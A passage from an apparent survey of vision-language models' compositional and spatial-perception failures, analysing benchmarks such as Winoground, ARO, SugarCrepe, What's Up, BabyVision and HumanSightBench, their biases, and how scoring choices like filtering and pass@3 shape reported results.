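These extra difficulties can't explain all of CLIP's failures, though. In Diwan and colleagues' run, its group score was 9.5%, or 38 items. Even if all 38 had been among the 171 untagged items, CLIP would still have failed 133 of those, more than a third of its 362 failures. The true share is probably higher, because CLIP did best on the items that weren't compositional, the only group on which it beat chance on all three scores.

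Thrush and colleagues' results show the same pattern. The 26 items that swap both things and relations include pairs such as "watching the present" and "presenting the watch", in which the words themselves change meaning. CLIP's text score on these items was 80.8%, slightly above the human score of 76.9%. On the 233 items that swap only relations or properties, CLIP's text score was 22.8%. Both easy groups are small, but they suggest that CLIP had much more trouble with how words combine than with captions that merely look alike.

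The same reasoning does not work for stronger models. GPT-4.1 failed the group score on about 121 items, and 229 items have at least one tag, so all its failures could be on items that are difficult for some other reason. It also had a group score of 91.1% on ColorSwap, a test in the same format whose captions swap colour words, which suggests it can handle at least some simple swaps. To find out how much of a newer model's failure is compositional, researchers would need to report its scores by tag, as Diwan and colleagues recommend.

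### Is the trouble in the text, or in linking it to the image?

A model might fail on the untagged items because it represents both captions in nearly the same way, or because it can't connect the difference between them to the images. To tell these possibilities apart, Diwan and colleagues generated paraphrases of each caption, such as "a person who looks at a cat on a screen" for "a human viewing a cat on a screen". They tested whether a linear probe could separate the paraphrases of one caption from those of the other.

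In LXMERT and UNITER, two models that process images and text together, the probe separated the captions perfectly in 81% and 85% of cases, compared with 11% and 19% with randomly assigned labels. These models therefore represented the difference between the captions. But other probes, trained to pick the right match from the models' combined image-and-text vectors, did little or no better than chance.

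Adding the paraphrases to the scoring barely helped either. UNITER's group score rose from 7.25% to 8.25% and LXMERT's from 2.75% to 3.25%. Diwan and colleagues conclude that the main problem is probably combining the text with the image.

This conclusion fits LXMERT and UNITER better than CLIP. In CLIP, the linear probe separated the paraphrases only 3.5% of the time, and a more flexible probe was only about ten points above chance on a related task. So CLIP's text encoder may have lost much of the difference before the model compares the text with the image.

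LXMERT also did poorly at the more basic task of finding a caption about the right things. When it ranked all 800 captions for an image, the right one was in its top ten only 16% of the time, compared with 78% for CLIP. A model that can't do this will fail Winoground whether or not it understands word order.

### Scores of newer models

Vision-language models that generate text now do much better than the models of 2022. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports a group score of 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model. *BEiTScore* (2026) reports 44.8% for VQAScore, a method that asks a model whether an image shows what a caption describes. The scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 below are from January 2025, on the Wizwand leaderboard *Vision-Language Compositional Reasoning on Winoground standard (test)*.

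| Score in % | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5 | 72.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.5 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5-XXL) | 60.8 | 55.3 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 71.0 | 48.8 | 42.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.8 | 27.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 30.8 | 11.5 | 9.5 |

The table includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it doesn't show how well the best current models would do. The ranking is also unreliable, because the researchers used different methods. Zhu, Zhang and Tang report that GPT-4V, which is older than GPT-4o, reached 58.75% with carefully designed prompts.

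Some methods help a model that is already fairly good. Bhattacharya used a program to break each caption into triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Qwen3-VL selected the triples relevant to the image and used them to judge the match, which raised its group score to 66.0%. But putting triples into LLaVA's prompt lowered its score from 27.5% to 20.3%. Training on hard negatives can also help, and raised the open model Molmo-7B's score from 49.5% to 54.8%.

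Bhattacharya also swapped the subject and object of the captions without changing the images. In the lightbulb item, this turns each caption into the other, so a model that understood both should now fail. Qwen3-VL's group score fell from 62.8% to 43.0%, while CLIP's fell only from 9.0% to 7.5%. Qwen3-VL's larger drop shows it is sensitive to the swap. In other items, however, the swap doesn't turn one caption into the other, so the 43.0% can't be read as the share of items on which Qwen3-VL ignored word order.

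### Why a prompted model's score is not like CLIP's

CLIP's inner product measures how well an image and a caption match, but with a model that generates text, researchers first have to decide how to get comparable scores for the four image-caption pairs. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) described this as "not straightforward".

One way to score an image paired with a caption is to ask the model "Does this image show …?", with the caption inserted, and use the probability that it answers "Yes". Zhu, Zhang and Tang did this with GPT-4.1. Each combination gets its own score, as with CLIP, but the model processes the image and the caption together, and the result can depend on the wording of the question. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which GPT-5 did not provide in September 2025, so the researchers used the older model.

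Another way is to use the probability that the model would write the caption when given the image. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, show how the language prior distorts this score. A model may prefer "people are cooking in a kitchen" to "people are posing in a kitchen" because cooking is more common there, even when the people in the photograph are posing. To correct for this, they divide by the caption's probability without a real image, which they can estimate by giving the model images of random noise:

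score = P(caption | image) / P(caption)^α

The setting α ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). The correction can change which caption the model ranks higher for an image, but not which image it ranks higher for a caption, because the caption's own probability is the same for both images. It can therefore change the text and group scores but not the image score. Lin and colleagues found that the correction improved results on Winoground.

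Researchers can also show a model both captions or both images and ask it to choose. Unlike CLIP, the model can then compare the options directly, which should help with the ambiguous items. This also changes the chance score, because a model that guesses independently on four such questions gets all of them right one time in sixteen, or 6.3%. Bhattacharya gives 6.3% as chance for the group score, but with four numerical scores the correct figure is 16.7%.

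CLIP's score can vary between papers. *BEiTScore* reports a group score of 9.5% for the large version of CLIP, while *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports 7.8% for what appears to be the same version.

A gap of a few points between a prompted model and a dual encoder therefore means little. The 60-point gap between GPT-4.1 and CLIP is much too large to dismiss this way. The yes-or-no question also does not seem to give a model an advantage by itself. Zhu, Zhang and Tang used the same kind of question with SmolVLM-256M, a tiny generative model, and it got a group score of 7.25%, the same as CLIP-B16.

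## ARO, SugarCrepe and tests of attributes, relations and word order

Winoground has only 400 items, and more than half of them involve some difficulty besides composition. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger and simpler test called ARO, short for attribution, relation and order. ARO also turned out to have a serious flaw, but the paper's explanation of why CLIP neglects word order has held up better than the test.

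### What ARO measured

Each item has one picture, and the model has to pick its correct caption. For the relation and attribute tests, the pictures come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects, their properties and their relations. A program cropped each picture to two large objects, wrote a true caption from the labels and made a false caption by swapping two parts of the true one.

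- The relation test has 23,937 items, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse".
- The attribution test has 28,748 items, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door".
- The order tests use whole captions from COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. The model has to find the original among four shuffled versions. One shuffle turns "a blue ball behind a green chair" into "a green chair" followed by the rest of the sentence in the wrong place.

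| Accuracy in % | Chance | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 50 | 59 | 59 | 73 | 24 |
| Attribution | 50 | 62 | 88 | 87 | 73 |
| Order (COCO) | 20 | 46 | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| Order (Flickr30k) | 20 | 59 | 37 | 47 | 13 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues slightly overstated the problem when they compared such models to a "bag of words", a representation that records which words a text contains but not their order. A model that ignored order would give every version of a caption the same score and perform at chance. CLIP did much better than chance on the order tests. FLAVA did much worse than chance on three of the four, so it must have responded to word order, but it often gave the wrong caption a higher score.

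The comparison fits "to the left of" and "to the right of" best, since all four models scored between 49% and 52% on them. These two relations make up almost two-thirds of the relation items, but they barely affect the scores in the table, which are averages over 48 relations. If every item counted equally, a model that guessed on these two relations and answered everything else correctly would score only 68%.

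### Why the words alone are enough

In contrastive training, CLIP only has to distinguish an image's own caption from the others in the batch. The words "horse", "eating" and "grass" are usually enough to identify the caption for a photograph of a horse eating grass, so learning whether the horse or the grass is eating would hardly lower the loss.

Order starts to matter only if the batch also contains "the grass is eating the horse". A text encoder that ignores order then gives both captions the same score, so the right one can get at most half of the probability, and the loss for this image is at least

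−log(1/2) ≈ 0.69

If this happened to one image in 10,000, ignoring word order would add only about 0.00007 to the average loss. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to learn word order.

Larger batches help models learn about objects much more than about relations. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, point out that a CLIP batch of 32,000 pairs will contain several kinds of dog, so the model has to learn what a Bernese mountain dog looks like. But two captions that differ only in a preposition will almost never appear in the same batch.

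Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked whether matching images and captions requires word order by running an ordinary retrieval test with shuffled inputs. In one version they shuffled all the words in each caption. In another they cut each image into nine pieces and shuffled the pieces. The table shows how often the model ranked a correct caption first for an image.

| Right caption first, in % | Undamaged | Words shuffled | Image pieces shuffled |
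|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, COCO | 81.4 | 69.0 | 59.4 |
| CLIP, COCO | 50.3 | 34.1 | 28.4 |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 97.2 | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 78.4 | 58.7 | 55.9 |

The researchers call the losses marginal, which is fair for BLIP on Flickr30k, but CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers on COCO. Some of this loss may have come from the unfamiliarity of scrambled text rather than the missing word order, since the models were trained on normal captions. Even so, CLIP often found the right caption among those for 5,000 images when all the captions were scrambled. A model can evidently do well at retrieval while making little use of word order, which is why years of retrieval tests had not exposed the problem.

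### NegCLIP

If the trouble is that confusable captions rarely share a batch, adding them to the batch should help. To make NegCLIP, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and gave every caption a hard negative, made by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases. For each image, they also added a similar image and its captions to the batch. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of CLIP on COCO without these additions.

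| Score in % | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO relation | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| ARO attribution | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| ARO order (COCO) | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| ARO order (Flickr30k) | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| ImageNet (recognizing objects) | 75 | 74 | 72 |

The control got worse at word order. This fits the explanation well, because further contrastive training without hard negatives does not reward a model for retaining whatever sensitivity to order it has. NegCLIP's gains were large, and its ImageNet score fell by only three points.

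NegCLIP's gains look less impressive when broken down by relation. Its score rose from 47% to 99% on "wearing" and from 60% to 100% on "standing on", but it stayed at 50% on left and right and fell from 56% to 29% on "behind" and from 64% to 43% on "under". A model can reject a caption that says a shirt is wearing a person without using the picture. With "to the left of", both captions are usually plausible, so the model needs the picture to choose between them. I think much of what NegCLIP learned was which captions sound normal.

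### Rejecting captions without the picture

Lin and colleagues tested this strategy by giving the captions, without the pictures, to ordinary language models and having them choose the more probable one. OPT, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 98% and 99% on the order tests, 85% on relations and 80% on attributes, beating NegCLIP on all four. The false captions can be ungrammatical, as in "a white duck the its wings while in water spreads", so a language model can rule them out without the picture.

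A high score on ARO is therefore not evidence that a model understands pictures. CLIP's low scores are still informative because it failed to reject captions that are recognizably wrong even without the picture. These scores show that CLIP is insensitive to word order, but not that it would get the order right if the captions were equally plausible.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found biases of this kind in all the composition tests they examined, and built a new test, *SugarCrepe*, to avoid them. A language model wrote fluent false captions by replacing or swapping parts of the true caption, or adding to it. The researchers then filtered the items with two text-only models, one for grammar and one for common sense, until neither could pick the true caption more often than chance.

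| Accuracy in % | ARO relation | ARO order (COCO) | SugarCrepe: replace | SugarCrepe: swap | SugarCrepe: add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| OPT, no picture | 84.7 | 97.9 | 58.5 | 66.6 | 45.8 |
| BLIP, given random noise as the picture | 87.6 | 98.6 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 70.9 |
| CLIP | 59.0 | 46.0 | 80.8 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| NegCLIP | 81.0 | 86.0 | 88.3 | 76.2 | 90.2 |

SugarCrepe is clearly harder to solve without the images. NegCLIP's lead over CLIP is also smaller, at 8 to 15 points compared with 40 on COCO order, and Hsieh and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had hugely overestimated the benefits of NegCLIP's kind of training. But the third row shows that SugarCrepe did not fully fix this problem, because BLIP still beat both CLIP and NegCLIP on swaps without seeing the images.

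### The biases that remained

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, surveyed 17 composition tests and found biases in most of them. They trained a captioning model, fine-tuned it on COCO captions and then used it without images. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for CLIP. Their best text-only method also beat CLIP by 1.4 points on VALSE and 7.6 points on VL-Checklist.

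Caption length explains part of this. A caption's log-probability is a sum with one negative term for each token, so adding words nearly always lowers the total. In SugarCrepe's "add" items, the false caption adds something to the true one. When the language model LLaMA-13B chose the caption with the higher total, it was right on 92.0% of the items with an added object, mostly because that meant choosing the shorter caption. When it chose by the average per token instead, it was right on only 16.3%.

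Style is another clue to which caption is true. People wrote SugarCrepe's true captions for COCO, while a language model generated the false ones, so a model that has learned the usual style of COCO captions can often tell them apart. Fine-tuning on COCO raised the blind captioner's score on replaced objects from 58.5% to 71.6%, although it gave the captioner no information about the test images.

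The filter left these clues in because it balanced the items only for the models it used. The filter's grammar model scores 46.2% on items with an added object, while two other models from the same family, trained for different purposes, score 88.5% and 96.6%. Filtering with more models would help, but any model left out of the filter could still detect a clue that the others missed.

SugarCrepe still has some value. CLIP scored 90.9% on items with a replaced object, far above the blind captioner, so it must have been using the pictures. Items with swapped objects test composition most directly, but the blind captioner scored 74.4% on them and CLIP scored 61.4%. A score in the seventies on these items is therefore very weak evidence that a model understands composition.

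Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source and scoring several images and captions together, as Winoground does. If each caption is right for one image and wrong for another, a model's bias toward one caption helps it on the first image but hurts it on the second.

### When a rewording is still true

*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) identifies a further gap in both ARO and SugarCrepe. Every altered caption in these tests is false, so a model could do well by marking down anything that looks altered, whether or not the meaning has changed. To catch this, a test also needs hard positives, which are altered captions that remain true.

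Take a photograph of a brown dog and a white cat sitting side by side:

| | Caption | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a brown dog next to a white cat | Yes |
| Hard negative | a white dog next to a brown cat | No |
| Hard positive | a white cat next to a brown dog | Yes |

All three captions use the same eight words, so a bag-of-words model would score them equally. A model that captured their meaning would score the original and the hard positive similarly and the hard negative lower.

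*The Hard Positive Truth* reports that models trained on hard negatives give low scores to altered captions whether or not the alteration changes the meaning. Every altered caption in their training is false, and the loss lowers its score, so the models never learn that some alterations preserve the meaning. The effect extends to kinds of alteration that weren't used in training. A model trained on swapped words also gives lower scores to captions with a replaced word, even when the replacement is harmless, such as "beside" for "next to". Models trained on replaced words do the same with swapped words.

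NegCLIP's training may have directly caused this mistake. One of its alterations swaps two noun phrases in a caption, which would turn the original above into the hard positive, and the training would then label it false. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed symmetric relations such as "next to" from ARO's relation test, but they don't describe doing the same for the training captions.

Some methods improve dual encoders without hard negatives. In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, Li, Huang and Tian (2026) hide the attribute and relation words in a caption and train CLIP to recover them using the picture. They also train it to reconstruct hidden matching parts of the picture from the caption. To fill in "eating" between "horse" and "grass", the model has to use more than a list of objects. This training raised CLIP's score on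 ARO relations from 58.7% to 73.1% and on SugarCrepe's relation items from 68.8% to 77.1%. The SugarCrepe gain is more interesting because text-only models score above 73.1% on ARO relations, though it's smaller and SugarCrepe has biases of its own.

### A dog on the table, and other photographs

To test spatial relations without rewarding blind guessing, Kamath and colleagues took their own photographs. Their test, What's Up, has 820 of them in 205 sets of four. One set shows a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of the same table. Another includes a dog on a table and under it. For each photograph, the model has to choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Each caption is right for exactly one photograph in the set, so any method that ignores the pictures scores 25%.

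On What's Up, experts answered all 100 sampled examples correctly, while the 18 models scored between 24.1% and 47.8%. The original CLIP got 31.0%, a larger version 26.1% and NegCLIP 34.4%, so most of NegCLIP's advantage on ARO disappeared once both captions were equally plausible. The best model, a version of BLIP trained to answer questions about images, came close to human accuracy on VQAv2, a popular test of general questions about photographs, but got more than half of What's Up wrong.

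Vision-language models struggle with spatial relations partly because training examples of them are rare and unclear. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP, and found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of captions. People seldom write that a fork is to the left of a knife. When they do write "left", it can mean the viewer's left or the left of the person in the picture.

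The word "background" is four times as common in LAION-2B as all of those prepositions together, so the researchers tested it in place of "behind". Two CLIP models trained on this data were right 52% of the time when choosing between captions such as "a mug behind a plate" and "a plate behind a mug", and 67% of the time when the captions used "with a mug in the background" instead. The photographs were the same, so the models had encoded some information about depth that they didn't use when the captions used "behind". The researchers found no other word like "background".

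More training did not solve the problem either. Fine-tuning CLIP on 300,000 examples, mostly about spatial relations, improved its scores by about 15 points on two tests with similar pictures but lowered its What's Up score from 31.0% to 26.7%. Kamath and colleagues also tried four million web captions containing prepositions, each paired with a hard negative with the opposite preposition. CLIP learned to narrow the choice down to those two captions but not to pick the right one. The training loss stayed at about 5.0. A model that split its probability evenly between the two captions would have a loss of only 0.69, so something else may also have gone wrong in this run.

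Dual encoders have since made little progress on these relations. Li and colleagues report that CLIP averages 41.8% across What's Up and its two companion tests, and their improved version averages 43.2%. Chance is 41.7%.

### Does learning to write captions help?

Unlike a contrastive model, a captioning model learns to predict each word from the picture and the words before it. After "the horse is eating the", it has to put most of its probability on "grass", so word order affects the loss on every caption, whatever else is in the batch. Parascandolo, Moratelli and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Graphical Models for Vision-Language Compositional Understanding*, add that contrastive training loses detail by compressing the caption and the picture into one vector each. They note that generative models usually do much better on composition tests.

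Some of this advantage comes from having learned how captions are usually worded. BLIP helps measure how much, because it contains both a dual encoder and a caption generator trained on the same data. Lin and colleagues scored captions with each part and also applied in full the correction for the language prior that they used on Winoground.

| BLIP's accuracy in % | ARO relation | ARO attribution | ARO order (COCO) | SugarCrepe: swap |
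|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | 63.1 | 81.6 | 34.3 | 73.8 |
| Caption's probability | 89.1 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| Caption's probability, corrected | 68.1 | 87.9 | 32.4 | 85.5 |

The correction eliminates the caption writer's 65-point lead on ARO's order test and cuts its lead on relations from 26 points to 5. On SugarCrepe's swaps, it keeps 12 points of its 17-point lead. The full correction can go too far because it favours rare captions, so the real advantage may be somewhat larger. Learning to write captions seems to help a model connect words to the right things in a picture, but much less than the raw ARO scores suggest.

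### Eight ways to ask about left and right

A generative model can also answer questions, which makes it possible to ask for the same fact in several ways. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, did this with TableTest. Its 4,032 main pictures each show two objects side by side on a table, such as a cupcake on the left and a blender on the right. The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, all of which could name at least 96% of the objects when shown one at a time. For comparison, they replaced the pictures with two sentences that stated which object was on which side. These are the results for Llama 3.2:

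| Task (accuracy in %) | With the picture | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| Is A to the left of or to the right of B? | 98 | 98 |
| The same, with "inside of" as a third option | 97 | 87 |
| Name the object on the left (or right) side of the table | 88 | 98 |
| Judge whether a statement is true or false | 86 | 99 |
| Pick a true statement from four | 86 | 93 |
| Fill in "left" or "right" | 74 | 93 |
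| Pick a false statement from four | 44 | 85 |
| Fill in both objects: "The … is to the left of the …" | 26 | 96 |

The first task requires all the information needed for the others. Llama's 98% shows that it could get the objects' positions from the picture, and the last column shows that it understood the questions. Yet it often failed when it had to do both at once, which points to readout and is hard to explain by poor vision alone. When the models had to pick a false statement, two of the four options were always correct answers, so chance was 50%. Llama scored 44%, and the other two models also fell below chance.

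The models' errors depended on how the statements were worded. InstructBLIP filled in the preposition correctly 92% of the time when the sentence named the left-hand object first, but only 12% when it named the right-hand object first, as if it answered "left" almost regardless of the picture. When Llama picked a true statement from four, 85% of its choices named the right-hand object first, although the other order was true just as often. All three models were also better at confirming true statements (88% on average) than at rejecting false ones (66%).

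The choice of prompt can therefore make the same model look nearly perfect or almost unable to do the task. Wording may also have affected the results on What's Up, which tested each model on only one form of the task, but the dual encoders scored too close to chance there for wording to be the whole explanation.

Larger models from the same period did better but were still unreliable. In *LRR-Bench* (2025), GPT-4o scored 78% on a basic test of position and the 72-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 scored 86%, both when reasoning before they answered. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that prompting models to think step by step made their spatial answers worse. When the researchers withheld the picture, models still described the scene in detail. One placed a cave below some trees, reasoning that caves are usually found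 there.

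## BabyVision, HumanSightBench and other tasks people find easy

BlindTest, VGCure and What's Up each examine a few skills with one or two styles of picture. Some later tests cover a much wider range of skills and pictures. They take questions from children's puzzles, clinical vision exams and web images, and use tasks that most people find easy.

### Puzzles for children

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, took their tasks from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example pictures and searched the web for similar ones. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable picture, and a question stayed in only if two experts agreed on both the answer and the reasoning. The finished test, BabyVision, came out in January 2026 with 388 questions in four areas:

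- fine-grained discrimination, such as finding the one figure that differs from its neighbours;
- visual tracking, such as following a line through a tangle or finding the way out of a maze;
- spatial perception, such as counting the blocks in a stack when some are out of sight;
- visual pattern recognition, such as choosing the picture that continues a sequence.

Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test. The models ran at their highest reasoning settings, and their scores are averages over repeated attempts.

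| Accuracy in % | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Doubao-1.8 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 92.3 | 46.2 | 27.3 | 39.2 | 14.3 |
| Visual tracking | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 15.7 | 13.7 |
| Spatial perception | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 24.7 | 12.8 |
| Pattern recognition | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 37.7 | 17.0 |
| All questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 14.2 |

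Scores vary a lot within each area. On one line-following task, Gemini got 83.3% and eight other models scored zero. On another, Gemini got 13.2% and GPT-5.2 got 31.6%, so following a line seems to involve more than one skill. In the main results, no model got more than 20.5% on counting blocks, while the adults got every answer right.

Scores have since risen. The best open model in the original comparison, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, scored 22.2%. Soon afterwards, Qwen reported up to 44.6% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B, which is still less than half of the adults' score.

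### How old is the model?

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Each age group had 20 children, who were given one 45-minute class period to finish. Most of the leading models scored below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently scored above that level, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

Each of the 20 questions is worth five points, so the gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds is about four questions. All the children came from a single school population. The comparison is good evidence that young children can do much of what these models can't, but it is too small to justify assigning a model a mental age.

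Chen and colleagues' results contradict their claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly". The three-year-olds scored lower than Gemini on the short test, and Gemini can't have scored much above 80%, since it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

### Do details get lost in words?

Chen and colleagues describe four ways in which the models fail, with an example of each from Gemini:

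- *Loss of fine detail.* Asked which piece fits a gap, Gemini described the pieces as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck" and chose the wrong one. The right answer depended on the exact outline.
- *Loss of a line's identity.* Three tangled lines joined pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini switched lines at a crossing and swapped two of the bins.
- *Failure of spatial imagination.* Gemini had to choose the side view of a solid object. It worked out the height of each column in words and got the outline wrong.
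- *Failure to find the pattern.* In a sequence of coloured octagons, Gemini followed the position of one colour and missed how the whole figure changed.

They trace all four to a "verbalization bottleneck". In their account, a model translates the picture into language before it reasons, and loses whatever language can't express, such as the precise curve of an edge.

Most vision-language models can draw on the image tokens throughout their answers, so this idea isn't literally true of them. It is more plausible as a description of the written reasoning. Gemini compared two short descriptions to check whether a puzzle piece fit, whereas a person would look from one outline to the other. But the written reasoning doesn't show whether the description caused the mistake or the outline was never clear in the image tokens.

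A training experiment gives the idea some support. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 more puzzles and trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on them with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model's BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, with gains of six or seven points in three of the areas, but its visual tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mostly improves reasoning in words, which does little to help a model follow a line. The model's starting scores were so low, though, that the tracking result could have other explanations.

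Words may not be the main obstacle, because models that answer by drawing also struggle. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions so that image generators could mark the answer on the picture. The best of the three they tested, Nano Banana Pro, averaged 18.3%, and none of the three solved any of the mazes. These scores aren't fairly comparable with those of models that answer in text, because image generators have weaknesses of their own and a maze counted as solved only if the drawn route matched the reference exactly.

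### Tests for stroke patients

Gene Tang and Katherine Storrs of the University of Auckland attribute the failures to the models' training data instead. For *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), they tested three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in late 2024. They used 29 clinical tests of the kind a neurologist might give a stroke patient and 22 tests based on classic psychology experiments. Most of the pictures can't have been in the models' training data, because the researchers either generated them or scanned them from clinical materials that are not online.

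Clinicians usually call an impairment significant if a patient scores more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults:

(patient's score − healthy average) / healthy standard deviation < −2

By this rule, GPT-4o and Claude each had significant deficits on 18 of 50 tests and Gemini on 16. These counts don't show how large the deficits were. If healthy adults averaged 98% on an easy test with a standard deviation of two points, a score of 93% would count as a deficit.

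The models slightly outperformed people at recognizing objects, even from an outline or a silhouette. They did much worse at comparing the lengths of lines, judging whether the gaps in two circles were in the same place, and matching unfamiliar blobs. All three models had similar strengths and weaknesses.

Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026) quotes Storrs calling this "an incredibly rare pattern of deficits in a human". A person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes, but most people with that condition also have trouble recognizing objects.

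Tang and Storrs suggest that the models learned this profile from captions, which name objects far more often than they describe the length of a line or the position of a gap. If so, more training on ordinary web images would not help much, but training on descriptions that include such details could.

Missing captions less obviously explain one of the clearest results. The models named separate letters and simple shapes as well as people did, but did much worse when the same letters and shapes overlapped. They knew the letters' names, so they must have had trouble separating them, much as with BlindTest's crowded pictures.

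Part of the gap between scores on object recognition and on simpler features could also come from the form of the questions. The object recognition tests mostly required naming an object, while many of the others required comparing two or three separate images. One set of clinical tests had only five questions per test, so a single mistake lowered the score by 20 points.

The study had appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by February 2026, but the models in its 2025 version date from the same period as those in the original BlindTest. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 perform.

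### HumanSightBench

HumanSightBench, from November 2026, has much newer results. Su and colleagues collected 2,876 questions with short answers, and each had to pass five checks:

1. The question is clear.
2. It has only one right answer.
3. The image alone supports that answer.
4. Ordinary adults can solve it.
5. Nobody can work out the answer from the text alone.

The fourth check required three adults to all answer correctly within a minute. They didn't see any model's answer, and they could zoom in on the picture but not edit it. If the researchers attributed a wrong answer to an isolated human slip, they could still keep the question after another independent review. A question that only 90% of adults can answer would still pass 73% of the time with three adults chosen at random.

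Each model had three attempts at every question, and the scores are pass@3.

| pass@3 in % | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | Seed-Evolving | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 1,318 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 54.6 | 28.8 |
| Shapes and charts | 722 | 82.5 | 73.1 | 70.8 | 57.9 |
| Colours, actions and other meaning | 201 | 66.7 | 70.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 181 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 46.4 |
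| Orientation and mirror images | 172 | 65.1 | 64.5 | 60.5 | 33.1 |
| Counting | 131 | 27.5 | 22.9 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Visual tracking | 118 | 66.9 | 57.6 | 53.4 | 29.7 |
| All questions | 2,876 | 65.6 | 63.9 | 58.4 | 37.2 |

(The total includes 33 questions about abstract concepts that the table leaves out.)

GPT-6 Astra had the best score on HumanSightBench, both overall and on counting. Its 84% on tracing lines suggests real progress on a task that many of the models in BabyVision failed, although HumanSightBench has only 25 line-tracing questions. Reading text and interpreting shapes and charts make up 71% of the benchmark, so the overall score depends mostly on them.

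Counting was the hardest skill for the eight models as a group. In an earlier round of testing, 62% of the counting questions were never solved by any model in any attempt, compared with 16% of the questions overall. In one counting example, the task is to find how many rings have exactly the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. This question seems to conflict with the researchers' rule against long manual counting. Unless the arrangement offers a shortcut, few people would get exactly 106 within a minute, so some of the counting questions may not be as easy for people as the checks imply.

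Other mistakes look more like those in VLMBias. Four models read the letters "cirto" in a comic-style speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all twelve attempts. Su and colleagues caution that their examples don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

### What the filter and the three attempts do to a score

Because Su and colleagues filtered out questions that models already answered reliably, GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% is not an estimate of how often it is right about everyday images. Suppose the filter removed a share r of the valid questions, and that GPT-6 Astra would have answered all of those correctly. Its score without the filter would be

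r + (1 − r) × 65.6%

The unfiltered score would be 82.8% if the filter removed half the questions and 96.6% if it removed nine in ten. Su and colleagues don't report how many they removed, so readers can't calculate the actual figure.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between skills. If models already answered most ordinary counting questions correctly, only unusually hard ones would remain, and counting would look like a greater weakness than it is. Qwen3.5-27B's near-perfect score on CountBench suggests this may have happened. BabyVision describes no such filter, so its scores are easier to interpret, at least as results on children's puzzles.

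Pass@3, by contrast, makes the models look better, since one right answer in three attempts is enough. GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 21.9% (a third of 65.6%) to the full 65.6%, and on counting anywhere from 9.2% to 27.5%. A user who asks once and doesn't know the answer gets no benefit from a correct answer the model might have given on another attempt.

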